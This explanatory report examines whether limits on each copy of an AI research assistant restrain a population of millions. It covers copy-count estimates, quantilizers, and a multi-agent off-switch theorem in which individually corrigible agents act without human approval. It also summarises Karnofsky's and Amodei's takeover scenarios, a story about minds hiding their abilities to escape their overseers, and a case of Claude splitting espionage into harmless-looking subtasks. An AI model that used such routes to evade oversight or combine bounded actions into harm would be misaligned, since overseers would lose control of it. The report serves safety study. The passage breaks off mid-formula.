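# Aggregate optimization by very large populations of AI research assistants

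## What is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and how many copies could run?

AI developers expect to run thousands to millions of copies of one capable model at once, many of them doing research. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called this prospect a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which has become its best-known name. Aggregate optimization is the combined effect of such a population in steering the world. It matters for AI safety because several proposals for keeping AI under control apply to each copy separately, by giving it a narrow task, a short working life or a limit on how hard it pursues results. These limits may or may not restrain a million copies that share a memory and a purpose.

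### The scenario and its forerunners

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how AI might improve human life, defines "powerful AI" by a list of properties. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has the tools of a remote worker and can work unsupervised on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The hardware used to train it can run millions of instances, a figure Amodei matched to the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned (given extra training) for particular jobs. Each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the speed figure on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20.

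Amodei did not expect this country to transform the world within days, because cells grow at their own pace, experiments often have to run one after another, some data do not exist yet, and laws and institutions slow things further. He suggested that people talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists talk about the marginal returns to labour. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

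The idea predates the phrase. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "collective superintelligence", a large number of smaller intellects, none necessarily exceptional, whose combined performance across many general domains far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, put numbers on a similar idea in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 as a single system that takes far more computing power to train than to run. Whoever trained it could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compared the copies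 to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a population in a scenario, with specific dates, in which AI automates its own development. The copy counts come from its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected a leading company at the end of 2027 to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. Dean warned that this estimate depends far more on the scenario's rapid progress than the chip production forecasts do. Kokotajlo and colleagues added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

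In January 2026, Amodei returned to the "country of geniuses" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to consider its dangers. He asked readers to picture 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, who take ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world takes.

### Instances, contexts and shared memory

A population of AI copies differs from a human population in a few ways that matter for the rest of this report. A language model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. To use the model, a developer loads the weights onto chips and feeds in text.

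An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. The context is all the material the instance works from: its instructions, the documents it has opened, the output of its tools and its reasoning so far. Instances of the same model have identical weights and differ only in their contexts, apart from some randomness in how models generate words. A new instance therefore starts with all the skills of the others but no record of what they have done.

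An instance loses whatever it works out on the job when its context ends, unless it writes the result down. *Shared memory* is any store that instances write to and later instances read, such as a code repository, a log or a message board. A *population* is all the instances running at once, whether or not they communicate. It becomes a *collective* when its members share information or divide up work. The difference is large in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, pointed out in October 2025 that millions of digital workers who pool what they learn could accumulate knowledge much faster than humans do.

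A *bounded instance* is one whose designers limit how hard, how long or how widely it pursues its task. The limit might be a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), an instruction to stop once an answer is good enough, or access to only one folder of files.

### Why developers want so many researchers

Good researchers are scarce, but an AI researcher costs little to copy once the first one exists. Amodei's main example is biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and they make them later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei argued that many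 such discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so more talented researchers could pursue them in parallel. He thought this could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more.

Automating alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is partly a defensive measure. AI models already help develop their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models can also speed up alignment research, so that it keeps pace with the systems it is meant to control. By August 2026 Anthropic considered such automation increasingly important "as AI begins to build itself".

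*How large of an army could you make*, a post from the online AI safety community, describes a blunter version of the plan, which is to build a human-level AI with the available safety techniques, copy it "loads of times", and set the copies to solve alignment. By the post's figures, some 200,000 AI researchers and engineers together do 547 years of capabilities research a day, while about a hundred safety researchers do around 0.2 years of safety research. The post's estimate for 2050 is that the training hardware alone could run about a million copies at 100 times human speed, doing roughly 274,000 years of work a day. If even a small part of that work were sound, it would far exceed the human effort, which makes the plan both attractive and worrying to people concerned about AI.

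### How many copies could run

To a first approximation, the way the developer trained the model determines how many copies could run. Let N be the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens in its training text. To process one token, called a forward pass, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about 4N more. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

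If the run took T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second. The same cluster, when it runs the finished model at 2N operations per token, produces

(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T tokens a second.

The result doesn't depend on the model's size, N, because a larger model needs more compute to run but also needed a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. If D is 30 trillion tokens of training text and T is 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 3D/T is 90 trillion divided by 8.64 million, or a little over 10 million tokens a second. That is enough for a million copies at 10 tokens a second each, or 100,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each.

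Whether ten tokens a second is fast depends on which human activity it is compared with. Epoch AI put human thinking at about 380 words a minute, which is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or eight tokens a second. By that estimate, each of the million copies thinks at about the pace of a person. But people type only about 40 words a minute, less than one token a second, so the copies write more than ten times as fast as people do. Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times is based on reading and writing speeds, while Dean's figure of 50 times is based on thinking speed and is much more demanding.

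Measuring finished work is stricter than either. Epoch AI drew on tests by METR, an organisation that compares AI models with skilled people on tasks of known length. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, 10 million tokens a second would match the output of about 36,000 to 360,000 people at work, but only on tasks that the model can do.

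These counts are all well below Karnofsky's several hundred million, and the same algebra explains the gap. Running the model with as much compute as its training used would produce 3D tokens, enough to run about 285,000 copies for a year at ten tokens a second. Karnofsky's count is at least a thousand times higher because it comes from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of AI timelines that assumes training takes much more compute relative to running. Such counts are very sensitive to one or two guesses. For example, *How large of an army could you make* assumes 10^17 operations for each second of human-equivalent thought, while Karnofsky used 10^14.

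### What the formula omits

The formula counts only arithmetic, but memory is often the bottleneck. To produce each token, the chips must also fetch the weights from memory. One fetch can serve many instances if they run in the same batch, but each instance also needs its own record of its context, the key-value cache, which grows as the instance reads. Memory then fills up before the processors are busy. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes this "memory capacity wall", where chips that serve language models can run far below their limits on both arithmetic and memory bandwidth at once because they have no room for more contexts.

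Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools, need especially large amounts of memory. Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, against 1.4 trillion for humans. Most of the agents' input was text they had already processed, and a count of generated tokens doesn't include this rereading.

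Utilization roughly indicates the size of the correction. Dean assumed that chips in training achieve 40 percent of their rated arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 percent for chips that run models. On those assumptions, the million copies shrink to between 125,000 and 750,000. Newer hardware raises the number again, since chip designers have noticed the same bottleneck. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In Nvidia's own benchmarks, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, one GB300 chip sustains 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. A manufacturer's figures for its newest product deserve some discount, but the gap is about forty-fold, so the improvement would still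 be large after one.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward, takes computing power that 6ND does not include. A developer with the same D and T therefore has a larger cluster than the formula implies and could run more copies. Reinforcement learning also tends to produce models that reason at length before they answer, so each piece of work takes more tokens.

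Experiments also limit the number of copies, because much of AI research consists of training trial models, and a chip that is training a model can't run an AI researcher at the same time. In Dean's forecast, the leading company of 2027 uses 35 percent of its computing power for experiments, 20 percent to generate synthetic training data, and only 6 percent to run its AI researchers. The forecast still reaches a million fast copies because the company has the equivalent of 15 to 20 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2024), and 6 percent of that is about one H100 per copy.

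### The newest published estimates

Epoch AI has tried twice to count AI workers directly. In October 2025 it considered only OpenAI. It estimated that the company's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided that figure by the number of tokens in a human working day. Estimating the tokens in a working day from human thinking speed gave 80 million workers, while using METR's task measurements gave 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI settled on a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

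The second estimate covers the whole world. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, from 2025 through 2027. It converts those shipments into a number of GB300-class chips, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Each agent is one continuous session of a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the resulting range as 33 million to 171 million agents. Since an agent runs 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a forty-hour week, these agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

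These figures count hours of work, not results, and Li and Bye note that data centre construction could delay the hardware. No single developer will have all of that hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share of 33 million to 171 million agents would be about 3 million to 26 million. If a developer gave its own research 6 percent of that, as in Dean's forecast, it would have between 200,000 and 1.5 million agents for research. Paying customers will compete for the rest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

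A million research instances at one company around the end of 2027 is therefore a reasonable working figure, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. That is a hundred times the 10,000 agents that have already worked on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The number of instances is a poor guide to results, because each extra instance contributes less and less when the work is hard to divide.

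### Why modest instances might be safe, and three questions

Ordinary experience gives some reason to hope that a population of bounded instances would be safe. The classic worry about advanced AI is that a system will pursue some goal without limit, gathering resources and resisting shutdown because both help with almost any goal. An instance that works on one proof for four hours and then stops has little reason to do either. Its mistakes are likely to be small, and people or other instances can check its output before anyone relies on it. Large human organisations achieve ambitious things with staff who mostly want to finish their part and go home. If AI worked the same way, a developer could get the research output of a country without building a single system with large aims.

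Karnofsky's argument is a reason for caution here because none of his copies is more capable than a human. The danger he describes comes from their number and coordination. But he assumed the coordination and put off the question of why AI systems would act together against people. Amodei deliberately left the same question open. He wrote that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and that the key question is whether it would. He allowed that its members' motivations might range from complete obedience to something strange and alien.

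The word "country" makes it easy to conflate three questions. The first is how capable the collective is, which depends on how many members it has, how fast they are, and how well they can divide up their work. The second is whether it has a single goal. The members' identical weights make this more plausible, but their different tasks and contexts make it less so, and Amodei reported that real models show a wide range of humanlike personas instead of a single narrow aim. The third is whether limits on the members also limit the collective. A project could continue for years even if each instance runs for at most four hours, as long as instances leave their notes in shared memory for others to pick up.

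A *strong optimizer* is a system that reliably steers the world into a small set of outcomes, across many domains and despite obstacles. Bounded instances would add up to one only if the collective were capable, its members worked toward the same goal, and their individual limits did not carry over to the group. A population can meet some of these conditions and not others. Human science is very capable but has no single goal. A million copies of a spell-checker have the same goal but almost no power. A relay of short-lived instances may escape every limit on its members' working hours and still achieve nothing of note. Whether the population behaves well is a separate question, since a strong optimizer might aim at something excellent, and a weak and disunited population can still do a lot of damage.

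## Do limits on each instance limit the whole?

Some limits on instances carry over to the collective, and others disappear once instances pool their work. Whether a limit carries over depends on what it restricts and how the instances' work is combined. Comparing these cases requires a measure of optimization that applies to both groups and individuals.

### How to measure optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, proposed the best-known measure of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post. Given a preference ordering over all possible outcomes, p is the fraction that rank at least as high as the outcome that occurred. The optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits, so each additional bit halves p. For example, if a laboratory picks one compound from a billion candidates and only 1,000 of them work at least as well, p is one in a million and the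 choice represents about 20 bits.

The calculation doesn't depend on who chose the compound, so five hundred chemists who divide up the search get the same score as one chemist who finds it alone.

Readers of the post objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. A million instances that each test one random compound have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of the best millionth, so they could score 20 bits without any skill. One commenter later distinguished power (the effect on the world) from effort (the search behind it). Safety depends mainly on power, because a harmful outcome does the same damage whether it was found by insight or brute force.

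The score also depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several proposed measures, starts from a default distribution, which can represent what happens if the optimizer does nothing or takes some standard action. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for a population of AI researchers, because a working computer program is extremely unlikely compared with random typing but quite likely compared with the output of a competent software team. For safety questions, the useful baseline is usually what people would have done with the same task.

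Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses robustness instead of improbability. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. The system includes both the workers and what they are working on. Flint's example is a team building a house inside a sealed chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the team puts it back the next day. A tree also qualifies because it keeps growing upward after losing a branch, although it can't be divided into an optimizer and a thing being optimized.

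A strong optimizer hits a small target, as Yudkowsky describes, and does so despite disturbances, as Flint describes. Neither property requires a single agent. In Flint's terms, the end of one instance's run is a disturbance, like the missing wall, and the project recovers from it if the next instance reads the notes and continues the work.

Flint also asked how easily a small change could give a system a different target. A robot's goal may be stored in a few memory registers, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean editing the DNA in every cell. A collective that takes its goals from one shared file would resemble the robot. Its operators could redirect it quickly, but so could anyone else who gained access to the file.

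### Limits on time

If a developer replaces every instance with a new one after one day, a million instances running at once still do a million days of work each day, or about 2,740 person-years, assuming they work at a human pace around the clock. The limit doesn't change this total, only how long one train of thought can continue unbroken.

Handovers take time, because each new instance must first read what its predecessors left. If an instance runs for L hours and needs r hours to catch up, it has a fraction 1 − r/L of its time left for new work. Two hours of reading leave 92 percent of a one-day run, but only half of a four-hour run. If catching up takes the whole run, the instances stop making progress. A time limit therefore restrains the collective when the work is hard to summarize. An instance can easily hand over a large proof that divides into separate lemmas, but may not be able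 to do the same with a half-formed idea about why an experiment failed. Developers have commercial reasons to improve their agents' notes, which reduces r and weakens the limit.

Time limits are also supposed to remove an instance's motive to gather resources. This works if the instance cares only about what happens during its run. An instance that cares about the project can still contribute to a plan that will finish long after its run ends.

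Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* takes this possibility to an extreme. A human civilization with an average IQ of 140 receives a message through flickering stars, one bit per second. Over many generations, people work out that their universe is a simulation and that the beings running it are much slower and less intelligent. Humanity decides to hide its abilities and escape. Most people enter cryonic suspension, while a crew of nine geniuses runs the Earth. Another hundred million people are born into that crew, grow old and enter suspension before the plan can begin. The aliens never suspect anything during the escape, which takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

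The story is fiction, and it assumes away the hardest part, which is keeping one aim and one set of records intact for half a billion years. Real institutions drift within decades. The humans in Yudkowsky's story also have short lives but no limit on their ambition. He was mainly arguing against treating "bounded" as "small". He pointed out that a supernova's power output is also bounded, but a flame-retardant suit is no protection against it. For a population of AI copies, the story supports only the conclusion that short individual lives do not rule out long-term plans.

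### Modest targets

A developer could instead limit how much each instance tries to achieve. *Satisficing* means choosing an option that is good enough and then stopping. Suppose the developer tells each instance to improve a piece of software by 1 percent, save the result to shared memory and stop. After 1,000 instances have done this in turn, each staying within its limit, the software is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times better by whatever measure they used.

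That figure depends on each gain being 1 percent of the current level. If each instance instead adds 1 percent of the original level, the total after 1,000 steps is only 11 times the starting point. If each percentage gain is 1 percent smaller than the one before, because the easy improvements run out, the total levels off at about 2.7 times the starting point. The same modest instruction can produce anything from a small improvement to an enormous one, depending on the returns to further work.

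A large population does not speed up this process either, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. A thousand one-day steps take 2.7 years, whether the developer has a thousand instances or a million. A thousand one-hour steps take about six weeks. A shorter time limit might therefore speed up a chain of modest improvements, as long as each instance can still finish its step.

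A fixed target, by contrast, limits the whole population as fully as it limits each instance. If the instruction is to bring an error rate down to 2 percent, the other instances have nothing left to do once one succeeds. But research instructions rarely set a fixed target. Researchers usually try to beat the best existing result, which changes each time someone succeeds.

Small steps can also add up to over-optimizing a proxy, a measure such as a test score that developers often use in place of the real goal. By Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal when someone optimizes it hard enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, describes several ways this happens. A single modest step rarely pushes a proxy that far, but the thousandth instance starts where the first 999 left off, so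 the collective can go as far as one strong optimizer. If each step is a 1 percent change, a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will not see the total change.

Even a single satisficer may not stay limited. It could get a "good enough" result by building a maximizer, and its small target gives it no particular reason not to.

### Quantilizers and harms that need a pattern

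Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the *quantilizer* partly to avoid this problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work, which appeared in 2016 as "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human worker might take, weighted by how likely the worker is to take them. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q, which is the top tenth if q = 0.1.

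Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.

Let c(a) be any nonnegative cost. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under γ. For q = 0.1, the limit is ten times the expected cost of relying on the human. The bound holds even if the designer does not know what the cost is, which matters because dangerous side effects are often the ones nobody thought of. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, explains a related result of Taylor's. If a designer will not let the probability of any action rise by more than a factor of 1/q, no other rule achieves more of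 the goal than quantilization.

With many instances, the guarantee depends on how their harms combine. Suppose N instances each quantilize independently, and compare them with N human workers who also act independently. If the total harm is the sum of separate harms, such as the damage from each worker's own mistakes, then the expected total is the sum of the expected individual harms. Each of these is at most 1/q times the human figure, so the total is too. With q = 0.1, a million quantilizers do at most ten times the expected harm of a million people, and the same factor of ten applies to a population of any size.

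Other harms require several actions together. The probability of a combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities, so each instance can contribute its own factor of 1/q, and a combination of actions from N instances can become up to (1/q)^N times as likely. The maximum increase depends on the number of actions in the pattern, not the size of the population. For q = 0.1, a harm that depends on pairs of actions can grow by a factor of up to 100, one that depends on five actions by up to 100,000, and one that depends on 20 actions by up to 10^20.

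A large factor does not always mean a large risk. The following figures are for a harm that occurs only if 20 particular instances each take one particular step.

| Chance that a human takes each step | Chance that 20 humans all do | Highest chance that 20 quantilizers all do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10^20 | certain |
| 5% | 1 in 10^26 | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 10^20 |

The factor is 10^20 in every row, but the result is alarming only when each step is fairly ordinary. This weakens the usual argument for quantilizers, that they avoid bizarre actions. A harmful combination could consist entirely of normal research steps, such as saving a file, granting a colleague access and launching a job.

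Population size matters again if any instance can supply any part of the pattern. Suppose the harm needs 20 different pieces, and a human has a one in ten million chance of producing each piece. Among a million people, each piece turns up about 10 percent of the time, and all 20 almost never do. A million quantilizers can each be ten times as likely to produce a given piece, so each piece turns up about 63 percent of the time, and all 20 turn up about once in 10,000 tries. The pieces must still come together, and shared memory is a natural place for that.

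These are all upper limits, so a joint pattern could become likely but won't necessarily do so. For 20 quantilizers to reach certainty in the first row of the table, each one's goal must rank its own step above everything else the human might have done. If their goals have nothing to do with the pattern, each instance takes its step about as often as a human would, and the combination remains extremely rare. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the instances share an objective.

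A person can also supply the missing coordination. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in 2025. The group had Claude break the campaign into subtasks that each looked harmless, then gave these to other copies of Claude. As with quantilizers, the harm came from the combination of subtasks, although these copies were not quantilizers.

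A single quantilizer that acts 20 times in a row has the same problem as 20 quantilizers that act once. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A later paper, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that harms are independent, which excludes many harms that depend on a pattern. A designer could restore the original bound by treating everything the population does as one action and quantilizing that, so that no harm would grow by more than a factor of ten. But the whole population could then select for good outcomes no more strongly than one quantilizer can.

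Limits on each instance can also fail to limit the whole when an instance delegates its work. MIRI argued that a quantilizer will avoid handing its work to a maximizer if that step would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant were less optimistic, noting in *Embedded Agency* that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization in the agents it builds. This problem is especially pressing in AI research because researchers launch powerful optimization processes every day when they train models. If the trusted distribution is based on what those researchers do, launching such a process would not be bizarre under it.

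### Choosing among outputs and dividing up work

Many copies do not always add up to much optimization. The simplest way to use a million instances is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. To compare this with quantilizing, both need the same unit. Relative entropy measures, in bits, how far a selection rule moves the distribution of results away from where it began. For a quantilizer it is log₂(1/q) or, for q = 0.1, about 3.3 bits. For the best of N independent answers, with no ties, it is

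log₂N − (1 − 1/N)/ln 2.

With N at one million, the first term is 19.9 and the second about 1.4, so the result is roughly 18.5 bits. Increasing N to one billion instances adds only ten more bits.

Twenty independent quantilizers that each handle a different part of a project contribute a total of about 66 bits (20 × 3.3). By this measure, they can apply over three times as much selection as a million instances that compete to give the best single answer. Those bits may not serve a single purpose, since 20 unrelated choices can be very selective without steering the world toward any particular outcome.

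With shared memory, the gains from competition between instances can accumulate. If the developer gives the winning answer to the next million instances as their starting point, each round can add up to 18.5 bits, and 50 rounds can add over 900. Natural selection works similarly, because each generation does little selecting but inherits the results of all the earlier ones.

### Can a purpose emerge that no member has?

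The arithmetic shows how much steering a collective could do, but it doesn't show whether bounded members would combine into something with plans of its own. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, examined this question in a thought experiment called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has an hour to answer a question and may pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who each have an hour and can consult further copies. If everyone asks ten sub-questions, and the tree has six levels below the first person, it contains 1,111,111 people. Each works on a small problem, and perhaps none of them understands the whole answer.

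In "Universality and consequentialism within HCH" (2019), Christiano considered whether such a tree could produce harmful, goal-directed behaviour that nobody in it intended. People following simple steps can together carry out calculations that none of them understands, and one of those calculations might be a search for plans that serve aims nobody chose. Christiano regarded this as an exotic way for HCH to fail. He thought the tree could guard against it by being "universal", which roughly means that the whole tree can understand anything that a process inside it has worked out.

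HCH is an idealization, and practical versions might be much weaker. Breaking a question into small parts for separate helpers is usually called factored cognition. Carey argued that methods of this kind, which imitate human reasoning, can basically produce only "speed-superintelligence", meaning systems that think faster than people but not better. Large numbers of such systems could still be dangerous, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

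The essay "Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth" (2022), by the pseudonymous author Veedrac, argues that the danger lies in the search for good answers rather than in agents. It describes a language model that has no goals and only answers questions. A user asks it how to get a large number of paperclips. One very effective answer is a short program that repeatedly asks the same model what to do next and carries out the reply. If the user runs the program, they have started an agent. Instances in a research collective routinely run code that other instances wrote, so a rule that keeps each instance from acting as an agent doesn't determine what their outputs do together. The argument is strongest for a model whose training selected very strongly for effective answers. A model that mostly imitates ordinary advice would be more likely to name a paperclip supplier than to write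 such a program.

K. Eric Drexler reached a more hopeful conclusion in "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each performing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Even developing new AI could be divided into such tasks. Drexler argued that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent with one goal, however capable its parts are. No standard method merges the preferences of several agents into a single set, and in game theory, rational agents may settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them.

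Flint's categories help show where Drexler and his critics differ. *The ground of optimization* places optimizing systems between Drexler's services and goal-directed agents. A face-recognition program is an AI service but not an optimizing system, and a tree is an optimizing system but not an agent. Even if Drexler is right that a collective of bounded services is not an agent, the collective could still steer toward a narrow target and recover from setbacks. His case is strongest when the services share no target, as with a translator and a circuit designer. It is weaker when a company assigns a million instances to improve its next model, because that collective has a target from the start. There, people's protection is their ability to change that target.

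In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues make a newer case for building AI from limited parts. Each agent would have a clear scope and explicit limits on what it can see, infer and do, and developers would be able to monitor how the agents interact. For example, no single agent in a company should be able to do all three of the following: access private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company. An attacker could use that combination to steal the data. They acknowledge that bounded agents can be recombined carelessly. The design has "reintroduced the monolith at a higher level" if coordinating the agents takes a highly capable agent with unrestricted access to information and tools.

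Hyland and colleagues' proposal fits a population of copies imperfectly because it relies on specialists that lack certain abilities. An agent that can only check code, for example, can't plan a fraud. Instances of one general model all have the same abilities, and usually only their instructions and permissions keep them to their tasks. Shared memory can also undo the permissions. If one instance reads private data, another reads the web and a third sends messages, a log that all three use can restore the combination that the permissions were meant to prevent.

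### A theorem about switching agents off

People could tolerate a powerful collective more easily if they could always stop it. An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proved that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when every member is corrigible.

They built on the off-switch game, a model of a single agent by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Acting has a value u, which the person knows but the agent doesn't, and switching off has a value of zero. Waiting is useful because the person tends to allow good actions and block bad ones. To account for human mistakes, the model assumes the person approves with probability e^(u/β)/(e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 1, the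 person approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time.

Suppose the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the agent is willing to wait exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. With σ and β both equal to 1, the range is −0.5 to 0.5. If μ is above 0.5, the agent expects the person's mistakes to do more harm than the person's knowledge would do good, so it acts without asking.

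The two-agent case adds a second agent with its own action and the same human overseer. Each agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is off. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no agent can do better by changing only its own. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without randomized choices, each agent likes waiting at least as much as its alternatives.

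Whether the group is corrigible then depends on how the values of the two actions combine. If the value of both together is u₁ + u₂, corrigibility carries over to the group, for any number of agents. The other agent's contribution is the same whether the first one acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Limits on each agent can fail to limit the pair if there is even a small bonus for both acting. Let the joint value be u₁ + u₂ + 0.15, and let the first agent expect 0.4 from its own action. If it expects to act alone, it waits, because 0.4 is inside the range where it waits. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action is worth 0.55 on average, which is outside that range, so it acts. If both agents expect 0.4 from each action, the same reasoning applies to both, and acting together without permission is an equilibrium. This doesn't require the agents to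 disagree, so it can happen with copies of one model. Such bonuses are common in research. For example, a new instrument and a method for analysing its data are worth more together than apart.

Disagreement can cause failures too. In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is 40 percent of the first campaign's value plus 60 percent of the second's. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other. The table shows the value each agent expects from each pair of choices, with agent 1's value first.

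| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to wait, because its expected value is 0.49 if it waits and 0.48 if it launches. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. The only equilibrium is for both to launch, although each would expect more if both waited. An agent that waits risks the manager approving only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

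The model is much simpler than a real collective. The agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs, and the failures Agrawal and colleagues worked out involve only two agents. Instances with a shared memory could agree either to wait or to act. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, so each system waits only if it trusts the other to wait. They also wrote that it is unclear whether such failures become more or less severe as the number of agents grows.

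The overseer's mistakes are one reason to expect trouble at scale. If the overseer never made any, waiting would never be worse than acting, however the values combined. The model keeps β fixed as agents join, but a person reviewing requests from a million instances will probably make more mistakes than one reviewing requests from two. Doubling β from 1 to 2 halves the range in which an agent waits, to between −0.25 and 0.25. An agent that expects 0.4 would then stop asking for permission, even if the values simply add up. Better tools for reviewing requests would widen the range again.

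Another approach is to stop obedience from competing with the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assigns separate values to obedience, limits on side effects and task success, and ranks them so strictly that no amount of success can outweigh disobedience. The paper proves that the probability of violating any of its safety properties stays bounded, even over many steps and when agents create further agents. The proof allows for small errors in the agents' learning and planning. But the probability can still be above zero, and if a million separately launched instances each had a one in 100,000 chance of a violation, about ten would commit one.

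## How much does each additional instance add?

A million instances won't do a million times the research of one. Some steps have to wait for others, and copies of one model often repeat each other's ideas and mistakes. The size of these losses largely determines how capable a collective can be, and estimates of the losses differ by orders of magnitude.

### Work that has to happen in order

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the simplest limit in 1967. Suppose a share s of a task has to proceed one step at a time, while any number of workers can divide up the rest. With n workers, the task goes faster by a factor of

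1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

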